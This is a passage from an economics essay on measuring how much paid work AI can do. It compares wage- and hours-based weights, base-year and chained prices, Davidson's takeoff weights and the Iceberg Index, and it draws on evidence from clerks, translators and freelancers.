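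That is very different from the two thirds that workers keep in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues. The results differ mainly because machines can do all essential tasks in Restrepo's model, whereas the simulation always leaves some that only people can do, and those tasks become extremely valuable.

If AI can do every task in Restrepo's economy, its coverage is 100% whether researchers weight tasks by current wages, by old wages or don't weight them at all. People would still earn wages, so AI might never pass a test that required paid human work to disappear. The choice of weights matters while AI can do only some tasks, which is also when people most need a measure of its progress.

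### Pay as a measure of what AI cannot do

Catalini and colleagues describe this intermediate period and conclude that "wage premia track automation difficulty". In their model, the cost of automating a task rises with its complexity and falls as more computing power and data become available. When that cost drops below what a worker would accept, pay for the task collapses towards the cost of computing. This can happen even to prestigious work that requires long training, as long as someone can measure the result. Pay for tasks that machines can't do rises with the productivity of the whole economy.

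Economic coverage gives the most weight to highly paid work when measuring AI's capability. If Catalini and colleagues are right, the highly paid work in an automated economy will be mostly work that AI can't do cheaply. An AI's coverage of current wages could then stay low for decades even as it learned one profession after another, because each profession would lose most of its weight soon after the AI learned it.

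This argument works better for high pay than for low pay. Buyers who can choose freely between a person and a machine will pay no more than the cheaper option costs, including any checking the machine's work needs. A task therefore pays well only if both options are expensive.

| | Many people can do it | Few people can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do it cheaply | Low pay | Low pay |
| Machines do it expensively or not at all | Low pay | High pay |

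Clearing restaurant tables, an example of Moravec's paradox, could stay in the bottom left cell for a long time, especially if workers displaced from other jobs move into it and keep pay down. Catalini and colleagues give too little weight to this possibility when they claim that wages must rise in work that machines can't do. After automation, a high wage would be fairly good evidence that AI can't do a task cheaply, but a low wage would be weak evidence either way.

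Wages for a task could stay high even after machines can do it, which would make them a misleading measure of AI capability. Licensing rules could keep doctors' fees high after a machine learns to prescribe. Customers may also want a person for reasons other than the quality of the result. Computers have played chess better than any human for many years, but audiences still follow human players and sponsors still pay them. Catalini and colleagues expect similar premiums for live theatre and handmade goods, where buyers value the human effort itself.

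They also expect people to earn high pay for checking AI's work and accepting responsibility for its mistakes. A hospital might use an AI to make its diagnoses and pay an experienced doctor to approve them. The hospital would be paying the doctor because it can't rely on the AI unsupervised, which is a different limit on the AI from being unable to diagnose patients.

Catalini and colleagues don't expect such salaries to be secure. Each time the doctor corrects a diagnosis, she creates data that developers can use to train a better system, and her large salary gives them a good reason to do it. Her pay today could therefore indicate what AI cannot yet do without her, but her corrections help make that measure outdated.

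## What happened to pay when machines took over tasks

Economic models differ on how far prices fall after automation and who gains from it. Of the tasks machines have already taken over, arithmetic has the longest record of what followed. Until the 1940s, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, and offices employed many more clerks to add up ledgers.

### From paid arithmetic to almost free arithmetic

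*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 calculating devices with a person working by hand, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The table shows the cost of doing the amount of calculation this person does in a million seconds, or 278 hours.

| Method | Cost in 2006 dollars |
|---|---|
| By hand | $458 |
| Machines of the late 19th century | $146 |
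| Machines of 1900–1939 | $92 |
| Machines of the 1940s | $26 |
| Computers of the 1960s | $0.034 |
| Computers of the 1980s | $0.000047 |
| Computers of 2000–2006 | $0.00000000014 |

The machine figures are medians for each period, and Nordhaus warns that those from before 1945 could be far off.

Adding machines reached offices decades before the price collapsed. In 1909, the manufacturer Burroughs reported that a clerk earning $8 a week took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand, but a minute and a half with its machine. If the clerk worked 50 hours a week, the machine cut the labour cost of the column from 2.4 cents to 0.4 cents. Burroughs was promoting its own product, but businesses bought such machines. Manufacturers had made about 8,200 calculating machines by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920.

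Someone still had to key in every number, which probably limited the savings. As late as 1946, a champion abacus user in Tokyo beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan, taking an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers compared with the operator's 120.

Electronic computers then brought the price down much faster. For six decades after the Second World War, the price of computing fell by more than a third every year relative to wages. To check his figures, Nordhaus had an ordinary personal computer add pairs of five-digit numbers a trillion times, which took 315 seconds. A person doing the same sums by hand without a break would need about 220,000 years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the price of computing has kept falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

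### The economic coverage of a calculator

If each of 150 million workers needed 2,000 hours of hand calculation done every year, machines could do all of it for about 15 cents at the computing costs of 2000–2006. This figure excludes software and the time people spend entering numbers, but the arithmetic that clerks used to do clearly accounts for almost none of today's spending. A machine that did only arithmetic would therefore have economic coverage close to zero at current weights, though at the wages and hours of 1900 it would cover all the pay that clerks received for adding.

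Spending on computing as a whole grew. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. Nordhaus estimates that the machine computing available for each hour of work increased by a factor of about 10^15 between 1900 and 2005, while its cost fell by a factor of about 10^12. Quantity rose faster than the price fell, which implies an elasticity of substitution above 1. His study of US industries implies a lower elasticity, about 0.75, for the economy as a whole.

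These figures leave out the wages of the clerks whom machines replaced, so total spending on calculation by people and machines must have grown by less. Much of the growth came from new uses, such as medical scans and weather forecasts. Automation shrank this task's share of spending only if the task is defined narrowly, as adding up ledgers, rather than as computing of every kind.

Tests that value a task by multiplying hours by a wage may not reflect the collapse in its price when machines take it over. American accounting clerks earned about $18.17 an hour in 2018. At that wage, adding a column of figures is worth $2.73 if it takes nine minutes by hand, but 2.5 cents if it takes five seconds with a spreadsheet. Zhou and colleagues timed people doing the office tasks from Baidu without AI, so the hours they recorded won't shrink as AI spreads, even if clients pay less for those tasks.

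### Two kinds of clerk

Machines took over most of the arithmetic in bookkeeping, and computers later took over much of the record-keeping, but the clerks who remained earned more. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares bookkeeping clerks with inventory clerks, who also did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Pay in the table is adjusted for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 |
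|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Accounting clerks: hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks: jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Inventory clerks: hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third, but their pay rose by 39%. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, while their pay fell by 13%.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to expertise, the knowledge or training a task requires. An occupation combines expert tasks with simpler ones, and a worker has to be able to do everything the computer doesn't. Computers took over basic bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with more of the problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining job, so it paid better. For inventory clerks, computers took over harder tasks, such as computing prices, and left counting, stocking and weighing, which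 more people could do, and the job paid worse.

Autor and Thompson tested this explanation on 303 US occupations by comparing official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured the expertise a task requires by how rare the words in its description are in ordinary reading. When the expertise required by an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18% relative to other occupations. Losing simple tasks was associated with higher pay, and losing expert tasks with lower pay. Once they accounted for expertise, the number of tasks an occupation lost had no statistically significant effect on its pay.

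The measure is crude. For example, it rates dental assistants as more expert than financial managers, who earn more than twice as much. Still, it accounts for 32% of the variation in average pay between occupations in 1980 and 49% in 2018, which supports the view that pay partly reflects how hard the work is for people.

Changes in expertise explain changes in pay much less well, accounting for only about 4% of the variation in pay growth that remains after allowing for broad occupation groups and the number of tasks. Autor and Thompson also can't clearly separate higher pay for the same workers from a change in who does the job. If the least skilled bookkeepers left, average pay would rise even if nobody got a raise. They also acknowledge that bookkeeping jobs may have declined simply because companies need only so much bookkeeping.

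Their figures can also be used to test how much pay and employment each affect economic coverage. Suppose an economy had only these two occupations, everyone worked the same hours, and an AI could do all of the accounting clerks' work but none of the inventory clerks' work.

| Pay taken from | Number of jobs taken from | The AI's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1980 | 73% |
| 2018 | 1980 | 81% |
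| 1980 | 2018 | 41% |
| 2018 | 2018 | 52% |

The change in pay alone would raise the AI's coverage by eight percentage points, while the change in employment alone would lower it by 32. Together they would lower it by 21 points, but someone who followed only wages would have expected it to rise.

### What generative AI does to scarce skills

The clerks' history mostly involves older software that followed explicit rules. Generative AI can also do work that nobody has written rules for, so it could take over more of the expert tasks. Experiments suggest that it does so in everyday writing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarizes a study by Noy and Zhang (2023) in which 453 professionals wrote press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and received grades about 18% higher, and the gap between stronger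 and weaker writers halved. Autor and Thompson's argument implies that writers' pay will fall if many more people can produce good writing.

In work where AI makes mistakes that are hard to spot, it may instead make the skill of recognizing them more valuable. In an experiment by Kim and Moon (2024) with 349 Korean students, ChatGPT lowered scores on a mathematics task, and weaker students lost the most because they struggled to recognize its wrong answers.

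### Translators and web developers after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms are a good place to look for effects on pay because clients agree a price for each job and can stop hiring at any time. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) covers freelancers on a large platform from May to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and from January to October 2023, after it. The researchers compared translators and web developers with freelancers in construction design, a field ChatGPT was unlikely to affect much. They matched the groups on experience, ratings and past prices, and found no significant difference in trends before the release. The table shows the estimated effects of ChatGPT.

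| | Translators | Web developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs accepted per month | −9.0% | +6.4% |
| Monthly earnings | −29.7% | +66.5% |

Earnings from translation fell much more than the number of jobs. The earnings figures include months without work, so the difference between the two declines does not show that the price of a job fell by about a quarter. About four fifths of the monthly records in the full data on translators show no translation job.

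Qiao and colleagues analysed the logarithm of earnings, which treats a drop from $300 a month to nothing as an enormous fall. Suppose translators typically earn $300 in a month with work, and the share of months with any translation work drops by six percentage points. Adding one dollar before taking the logarithm, a common way to handle zeros, would then produce an estimated 29% fall in earnings even if no price had changed.

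The actual drop was probably close to that. Translation's share of the jobs a freelancer accepted, counted as zero in months without any, fell by 5.7 percentage points. The same calculation accounts for most of the web developers' gain. These estimates are therefore good evidence that the amount of work changed, but little evidence about the price of a job.

Experienced translators seemed more likely to leave the market than less experienced ones. This fits Autor and Thompson's account if AI took over the expert part of translation. It also makes average prices harder to interpret, because the average falls when the translators who charged the most leave, even if the rest charge the same as before.

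The developers' gains may not have lasted. Qiao and colleagues propose that better AI helps freelancers up to a point and harms them after it. A developer who still has to plan and debug a website can take on more work with a better assistant, but once the AI can build the whole website for clients, she loses work with each improvement. They tested this by adding eleven more markets and treating GPT-4 as a second improvement. In some markets, ChatGPT's release helped freelancers and GPT-4 then harmed them, but no market showed the reverse. AI systems have become far better at programming since then, so web development may have passed the turning point too.

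### Writing, coding and illustration

Later studies of freelancing also provide more evidence about the quantity of work than about its price. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Demirci and colleagues, 2025) found that postings for automatable writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to more manual jobs. Postings for image creation fell by 17%. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found large falls in demand for writing and translation, especially for short jobs, and mixed effects on work that AI complements.

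The result for coding seems to conflict with the gains in web development, perhaps because Demirci and colleagues counted the jobs that clients advertised, while Qiao and colleagues counted the jobs that established freelancers accepted. Clients might stop advertising small fixes that AI can now do, while developers with a good record still find larger projects. The difference could also come from the comparison groups or from how the researchers defined coding work.

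Some evidence on illustrators' earnings comes from Upwork, which Hui and colleagues studied after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) reports that freelancers in design, image editing and art had fewer jobs and lower pay, and that even high-quality freelancers lost out. But an artist's earnings can fall because she sells fewer pictures, so this doesn't establish how far the price of a picture fell.

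In translation, the task has changed. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes platforms that impose poorly paid "post-editing", in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. The machine has already done part of the job, so a lower rate for post-editing isn't simply a lower price for translation. The paper also reports that technology-related jobs for linguists seem healthy, and cites a translator who argues that the top of the market still needs highly skilled people.

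Many translators say they have lost work to AI. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a UK survey of 787 members of a trade organization, in which 36% reported job losses from AI. This is a rough measure of how common such losses are, because translators who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, and some might have lost it even without AI.

### How quickly pay adjusts

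Demand for freelance work can respond to a new AI tool within months. In the data from Qiao and colleagues, the fall in translation jobs grew after March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that clients needed time to find out whether ChatGPT could replace a translator. The effect on web developers was steadier, perhaps because developers could start using it at once.

Prices may also adjust quickly when clients have the same tools as the people they hire. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, concludes that the price of a job then depends on how long it takes with AI. Suppose a freelancer charges $10 an hour for a job that used to take four hours and now takes one. The price falls from $40 to $10, although her hourly rate hasn't changed. Thirty interviews are too few to show how often this happens, but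 when it does, wage statistics could miss a large fall in the price of a task.

Pay in ordinary jobs probably adjusts more slowly. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* points out that standard models of automation assume displaced workers move smoothly into other work, at lower pay if necessary. But some spend time unemployed, and employers may be slow to cut wages. When AI reduces demand for an occupation, the number of jobs can therefore fall well before pay does.

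The two kinds of clerk show roughly how slowly relative pay can change. Accounting clerks earned 9% less than inventory clerks in 1980 and 46% more in 2018. Spread evenly over 38 years, the change in their wage ratio is about 1.2% a year. That would greatly distort comparisons across decades but barely affect a comparison between AI systems released a year apart. Researchers can therefore use current occupational wages for short-run comparisons, provided they also keep the hours of work in each occupation fixed.

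An occupation's wage covers many tasks, so an accounting clerk's pay can rise while the price of adding up a column falls to almost nothing. Prices for individual freelance projects could go out of date much sooner. If the designers of a freelance test updated its prices every year, the same AI could be credited with less money each year for identical work.

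## Whether prices fixed at a base year solve the problem

Updating prices every year can make an unchanged AI look less valuable. Researchers can avoid this by using wages from a single base year in every later measurement. Base-year weights pass the invariance test that current weights fail. If a reform halves lawyers' pay, an AI that drafts contracts keeps its score because the measure still uses lawyers' wages from before the reform.

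### Davidson's 2020 weights

The most developed version of this idea is in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which is about how long AI might take to go from doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it. Cognitive work is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. For a plumber, it includes working out why a pipe leaks and how to fix it, but not turning the wrench.

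Davidson needs weights because AI can do some tasks and not others, and nobody can put a percentage on that without deciding how much each task counts. He uses pay:

weight of a task = total pay people earn while doing it / total pay people earn

An accountant who earns $40 an hour and spends ten hours a week reconciling accounts adds $400 a week to the wages counted for that task. An AI's economic coverage is the sum of the weights of the tasks it can do, using 2020 wages and hours.

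Under his second definition, which he considers more precise, a task's weight is the percentage by which GDP would rise if people did 1% more of it. The two definitions agree if the economy allocates its workers efficiently, but employers' power over pay can make them differ. If some workers receive only 80% of what they add to revenue and others receive all of it, the first definition gives the underpaid workers' tasks too little weight relative to the others'.

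Davidson fixes the weights because automated tasks, such as growing food, tend to lose economic importance, while health care and education gain it. He chose 2020 as the base year for convenience, but the pandemic closed restaurants and grounded flights that year, so its wage bills probably lean towards jobs that people could do from home.

The choice of base year doesn't affect the end of Davidson's scale, because an AI that can do every task has 100% coverage whatever the weights are. The starting point of 20% does depend on the year, and Davidson calls it fairly arbitrary in the summary published by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research. He thought 5% would be too low, because one success such as automated driving might be enough to reach it, and 50% too high, because AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

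### What "readily" means

Davidson counts a task only if AI can "readily" perform it, meaning that it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and change their working methods, and that they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. Processing a company's invoices doesn't count if the company would have to spend five years rebuilding its records before AI could do it.

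The first condition makes the measure depend on current prices again. Suppose a company would have to spend $90,000 adapting its systems so that an AI could take over 4,000 hours of clerical work. At $25 an hour, it would save $100,000, so the change would be profitable. If clerks' pay falls to $20 an hour, it would save only $80,000, and the AI no longer counts as able to "readily" do the work. The task then drops out of the total, even though neither its 2020 weight nor the AI has changed. Researchers could prevent this by using 2020 wages to judge profitability too.

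Davidson distinguishes AI that can readily perform a task from AI that could readily automate it. Automation also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. If one copy of a system used most of the world's chips, it might be able to perform every task but automate almost none. His forecasts of the time from 20% to 100% use the automation standard, which is stricter.

He mostly leaves the cost of running AI out of the measure. At the prices he quotes, enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so he expected AI to be cheaper than people once it was good enough. He acknowledges that a system might be very expensive when it can first do a task, and that high demand could raise the price of chips.

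In 2023, Davidson inferred from AI's revenue that it could readily perform less than 1% of tasks. The world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages, so 1% of that is $500 billion, while estimates of AI revenue were between $10 billion and $100 billion. The inference compares revenue at current prices with work valued at old prices. If AI sells its work for a twentieth of what people used to charge, $100 billion of revenue replaces $2 trillion of wages, or 4%. Revenue also leaves out tasks that AI could do but nobody has yet given it. The true figure may well have been below 1%, but revenue isn't enough to establish that.

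### The weaknesses Davidson lists

An appendix to the report answers five objections to talking about a percentage of tasks. Davidson admits that precise measurement would be very hard. Researchers would have to go through what each person does at work and judge whether AI could do it with limited engineering, making many arbitrary decisions. He replies that a sceptic can treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale running from today's AI to AGI. Such a scale is enough for his simulation, which needs a quantity that rises to 100%, but not for someone who wants to know whether AI can do most paid work.

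Whether AI can do a task also depends on which tasks around it are already automated. Once a company takes its orders through a website, software can check them far more easily than handwritten ones. The same AI could therefore cover more work in 2030 than in 2020 without any change in its abilities or the weights. Davidson agrees, but says he sees no way to include this without making his model much more complicated.

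New tasks are a more serious problem. An AI that can do everything people did for pay in 2020 might not be able to do the jobs that have appeared since. Davidson suggests treating a new task as a new use for an old one that AI still can't do. The old task then becomes more important, as his economic model already predicts for unautomated work.

This answer works better for the model than for the measure. If a new industry doubles the importance of negotiating in person, the model can show the effect on growth, but the percentage still uses negotiation's 2020 weight. Davidson concedes that the objection makes the idea of a percentage of tasks "less useful and meaningful".

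AI can also create value by making new ways of working possible, which Davidson represents as extra output from tasks that AI already does. Fixed coverage does not count that extra output. If AI interprets at millions of meetings where nobody would have hired an interpreter, its coverage includes only the interpreting that people were paid for in 2020.

The remaining objection is that machines had already automated more than 70% of the tasks of 1700 without causing explosive growth. Davidson answers that growth depends on how quickly tasks are automated. Automating 90% of tasks could raise output per person tenfold, which is less than 1% a year if it takes 300 years but more than 20% a year if it takes ten. This explains why growth was slow, but leaves open whether 70% coverage indicates anything about intelligence.

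### The cost of a fixed bundle

Mazeika and colleagues use fixed prices differently in the Remote Labor Index. Their "autoflation" measures how much AI reduces the cost of the test's freelance projects:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable cost of each project / sum of the human costs)

The cheapest acceptable cost is the freelancer's fee, unless an AI completes the project for less, in which case it is the cost of running that AI. The list of projects and the fees never change, so a later fall in freelancers' pay has no effect.

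If the bundle is the $4,000 of work in the invented economy and AI can draft contracts, the result depends on what an hour's worth of drafting costs.

| Cost of AI drafting, per hour of lawyer's work | Total bill | Autoflation | Base-year coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | $3,980 | 0.5% | 50% |
| $17.67 (including a lawyer's checks) | $2,353 | 41.2% | 50% |
| $5 | $2,100 | 47.5% | 50% |
| Nothing | $2,000 | 50% | 50% |

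As long as AI is cheaper than people at the work it can do, autoflation equals base-year coverage multiplied by the average saving on that work. If AI costs $5 an hour, the saving is 95%, so 50% coverage gives autoflation of 47.5%. Autoflation therefore cannot exceed coverage. When the index launched, GPT-5 earned 0.8% of the available money, so even if it had been free to run, it could not have raised autoflation above 0.8% by itself.

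A client would probably find autoflation more useful than coverage, because a machine that costs $99 to do $100 of work saves the client only $1. Autoflation is a worse measure of capability, since cheaper electricity could raise it without any improvement in AI. The formula also uses the cheapest successful AI for each project, so it describes what a client could do with all the tested systems together.

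Actual savings could be smaller, because the formula includes no cost for failed attempts or for detecting them, and a client can't know in advance which projects an AI will complete. But a fixed bundle also ignores that clients can order more animation when it becomes cheap, or replace other things with it, so they may gain more than they save on the projects they used to buy.

### Base-year, current and chained prices

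Statisticians have a similar difficulty when they measure economic growth. If some prices fall much more than others, the growth they measure depends on which year's prices they use. John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), an essay on why GDP can hide technological progress, gives an example with two goods in which a new technique makes brass ten times cheaper and people buy five times as much of it.

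| | Price of apples | Apples bought | Price of brass | Brass bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 | 3 | $1.00 | 3 |
| After | $1 | 3 | $0.10 | 15 |

At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, the same quantities give an increase of 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates the country's GDP, used to value output at the prices of a fixed year. It switched to chained weights in 1996 because computer prices had fallen so far that its growth figures depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of year. It now calculates growth between each pair of consecutive years at both years' prices, takes the geometric mean of the two results, and multiplies the yearly figures together. In the apples and brass example, the mean is the square root of 3 × 1.36, so the economy roughly doubles.

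Chaining works well for growth because prices rarely change much in a single year. Coverage is a share of work, so it needs a different formula. One possibility is to record what share of the work people are still paid for AI learns to do each year, and combine the shares:

chained coverage = 1 − (1 − first year's share) × (1 − second year's share) × …

This measure isn't circular. If AI learns a tenth of the remaining paid work each year, chained coverage reaches 65% after ten years instead of staying at 10%.

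But chained coverage depends on when the AI learned each task. Suppose an AI learns contract drafting, which is half of the $4,000 wage bill. Bookkeepers' pay then falls from $25 an hour to $15, which leaves bookkeeping at $600 of the remaining $1,600. If the AI learns bookkeeping after this pay cut, its chained coverage is 69%. An AI that learned both tasks before the cut would have 75%. The two systems can do the same work, so chaining fails the invariance test that fixed weights pass.

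### What a cheap good is worth

Wentworth's example resembles the fall in the price of contract drafting. When technology makes a good much cheaper, valuing output at recent prices gives that good little weight, even for years when it was expensive. He argues that real GDP therefore mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. By official figures, the US economy has grown about sixfold since 1960, but he thinks a laptop, a smartphone and an internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred years' average income in 1960, if anyone could have made them.

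Wentworth concludes that GDP could look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because statisticians would value output at the prices that followed the jump. Goods that AI hadn't made cheaper, such as paintings by old masters, would dominate the figures. Chaining changes the details, but he believes the conclusion still holds over long periods.

Economists usually reply that a low price correctly measures what one more unit is worth. A few computers in 1960 did jobs that governments and banks would have paid very high prices for, while many of today's chips are used to play videos. Valuing every chip at the 1960 price would treat them all as if they did jobs that valuable.

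In the brass example, people bought 12 extra units after the price fell from $1 to ten cents. They hadn't been willing to pay $1 for those units, but they were willing to pay at least ten cents, so the units are worth between $1.20 (at the new price) and $12 (at the old price) in total. If the value of an extra unit falls steadily from $1 to ten cents, the true figure is about $6.60.

Wentworth later added that using 1960 prices wouldn't measure people's well-being either. He still prefers them for judging how strange the future would seem to someone alive today. The economist Philip Trammell objects that new goods can make old prices misleading for that purpose too. If someone found a cheap way to make caviar and someone else built a car that ran on it, drivers would burn huge amounts. GDP would soar if that caviar were valued at this year's prices, though the world would look much the same.

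Davidson's weights largely avoid this dispute because they combine 2020 prices with 2020 quantities. The problem arises when someone multiplies old prices by the much larger quantities that machines produce. At the US minimum wage, the trillion additions that Nordhaus's computer did in about five minutes would cost about $14 billion by hand, which nobody would have paid. Base-year wages can therefore show what share of past work an AI can do, but they greatly overstate the total value of its output.

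### Tractors and the wages of 1900

An old base year shows more clearly what fixed weights measure. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, compared with fewer than 2% now, although farms today produce far more food. Tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines caused much of this change, and fertilizer and better seeds contributed. If machines could do all the farm work of 1900, they would cover about 40% of that year's jobs.

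Tractors' coverage measured by pay would be lower if farm work paid badly. If farm workers earned half as much as everyone else, farming accounted for 25% of all pay. The true figure is hard to establish from wage records because many farmers worked for themselves and their families often worked without wages. Even 25% is above the 20% at which Davidson starts timing, although tractors have no intelligence.

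If machines have automated more than 70% of the tasks of 1700, weighted by that year's prices, then they can do "most economically valuable work" by that measure. A definition of AGI based only on the share of tasks machines can do at 1700 prices would therefore count the world's looms, trains and tractors as AGI.

OpenAI's charter partly avoids this problem because it requires "highly autonomous systems" and most tractors need a driver. Davidson's definition avoids more of it because it counts only cognitive tasks. Tractors took over the pulling, but farmers still decided what to plant and when to harvest.

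Restricting the measure to cognitive work doesn't entirely remove the problem. If half of all pay for cognitive work went to clerks adding up figures, a pocket calculator would have 50% coverage even though it can only do arithmetic. High coverage is evidence of general ability only if pay in the base year was spread over many different kinds of work. That is truer of cognitive work in 2020 than it was of all work in 1700 or 1900, so Davidson's year is a much better choice than either. Reporting the number of distinct occupations an AI can handle, along with the percentage, would make it easier to spot a system with high coverage but narrow ability.

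### What a fixed year leaves in place

Fixing prices at a base year stops scores from drifting as wages change, but it doesn't make wages a better measure of difficulty, because any distortions in that year's wages remain. If licensing rules raised the price of a child health check in the base year, the check keeps the extra weight even after the law changes. The effects of weak bargaining power, extra pay for dangerous conditions and the low wages of restaurant workers also stay in the weights.

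Researchers can also disagree about which base year to use. The blog post *Why We Should Abandon Real GDP as a Measure of Economic Activity* (Economics from the Top Down, 2019) argues that prices can't support objective measurement because, unlike the units of natural science, they are unstable. Fixing the year makes the unit stable, but there is no constant rate for converting coverage at one year's wages into coverage at another's, as there is for converting pounds into kilograms.

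In the three-task economy, the AI that does everything except draft contracts has 50% coverage with a base year before the legal reform and 67% with one after it. Two researchers who use different base years could therefore agree on what the AI can do and still disagree permanently about whether it does most of the work. Publishing results for several base years would at least show readers when the choice matters.

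A fixed year also becomes less relevant as work changes. For example, there is no 2020 wage for supervising a team of AI agents. A later base year would include the new work, but AI may already have changed that year's wages. If a score jumps after the base year is moved, the new weights could be the cause, so researchers would need to recalculate earlier scores with those weights before claiming progress.

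### Hours instead of wages

Researchers could also weight tasks by how long they take people. In the invented economy, the AI that drafts contracts would have 20% coverage both before and after the reform of lawyers' pay. Weighting by hours removes the direct effects of licences, unions and employers' power on the weights. It also gives the same weight to a programmer in India and one in the United States if they take equally long over the same job. Researchers can include unpaid work, such as planning meals for a sick parent, by using surveys of how people spend their time.

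Coverage measured by hours also drifts if researchers use current-year hours. In the example of the AI that does accounting clerks' work but not inventory clerks', coverage by hours falls from 75% in 1980 to 43% in 2018, a drop of 32 points, compared with 21 points at current pay. Fixing the year matters at least as much as choosing between hours and wages.

METR's time horizons measure AI capability in human hours. METR estimates how long each task in its test takes a skilled person, runs an AI on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. An AI with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't depend on wages or the number of people in each occupation, so an economic shock can't change it. But it doesn't measure coverage, the share of the economy's work that the AI can do, and METR's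 tasks are mostly in software and related technical fields.

The time a task takes depends on the person's tools. Spreadsheets, for example, made adding up columns of figures faster. If METR timed people again with AI assistants, many of its tasks would take less time, and a model that completed the same tasks would appear to have a shorter horizon. Time-based measures therefore need a fixed set of tools, much as wage-based measures need a fixed base year.

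Longer tasks tend to be harder for AI, but an hour of one kind of work can be much harder than an hour of another. Moravec's paradox applies to hours as well as pay, because clearing a table takes a person only a few minutes but is hard for AI.

Using hours also loses the information in prices about what buyers want. That loss is acceptable for tracking the length of tasks an AI can handle, but not for estimating how much income AI could affect.

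## Whether economic coverage measures capability, use or permission

An estimate of how much income AI could affect depends on how researchers weight tasks and when they count a task as covered. They can count the tasks an AI can do, the tasks people use it for, or the tasks that laws, employers and developers allow it to do. All three kinds of figures appear under names such as coverage, exposure and adoption, so they are easy to confuse.

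### One system, three figures

Suppose an AI can keep books and draft contracts as well as people can, but can't do care work. In the three-task economy, the law allows only lawyers to draft contracts and requires care homes to employ people. Some firms have handed part of their bookkeeping to the AI, and a few clients use it to draft contracts despite the law.

| Task | Wage bill | AI can do | AI may do | People use AI for |
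|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $300 |
| Contract drafting | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $100 |
| Care work | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Coverage | | 75% | 25% | 10% |

If lawmakers dropped the rule about contracts, the second figure would immediately rise to 75%, although the AI would be the same. The third figure might take years to rise.

The three figures don't nest inside one another. People sometimes use AI where a rule forbids it, as with the $100 of contracts. AI can also be permitted to do work it isn't capable of, such as clearing restaurant tables, which no law stops a robot from doing.

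Knowing only that the AI can do 75% of the work and that people use it for 10% doesn't explain the gap. Here, contracts account for 47.5 of the 65 percentage points, and closing that part would take a change in the law. Bookkeeping accounts for the other 17.5 points, where firms need time, software and training.

### Counting tools in the Iceberg Index

Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, estimate that AI can perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. They mean this as a measure of capability and say it doesn't predict job losses or how quickly firms will adopt AI.

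They used O\*NET to describe 923 occupations by the skills each one needs, and catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools. Some tools came from the automation platform Zapier and the OpenTools directory. Others were connectors for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets language models operate other software. A language model read each tool's description and inferred which skills it could perform, and people reviewed the results. A skill counts as automatable if a language model could use an existing tool for the relevant tasks. The dollar value comes from the number of workers in each occupation and their median wage.

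A tool's existence is weak evidence that AI can do the work well. A connector may let a language model open a company's accounts and change the entries, but someone has to test whether the changes are correct. The agents in *AlphaEval*, for example, could read résumés but were poor at picking whom to interview. Tool descriptions also tend to come from the people who built the tools, who have little reason to list their failures.

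The method can also underestimate capability, because a general-purpose model may do a task for which nobody has published a special tool. The index wouldn't change if developers released a much better model but the catalogue stayed the same, and it could rise if they listed another thousand tools that existing models used badly.

Chopra and colleagues call the index an upper bound because it assumes that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to others. They also call it conservative because it leaves out models that nobody has yet packaged into products. Both descriptions may be right about the errors they refer to, but those errors run in opposite directions, so the direction of the overall error is unknown.

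The paper compares the 11.7% with a "Surface Index" of 2.2%, or $211 billion, which it describes as visible AI adoption. But both figures are calculated the same way, except that the smaller one covers only computing and technology jobs. The fivefold difference therefore comes from which occupations are counted and doesn't measure how much of AI's capability people use.

The researchers checked the Surface Index by sorting US states into three groups by their scores, and again by how much people there use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The two groupings agreed for 69% of states, compared with a little over a third expected from random sorting. This suggests the index identifies places with a lot of computing work. The comparison doesn't test whether AI does that work well, and it doesn't cover the administrative and financial jobs that make up most of the 11.7%.

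### What Claude's users do with it

In March 2026, Anthropic compared what language models could in theory speed up with what people use Claude for at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while observed use of Claude covered 33%.

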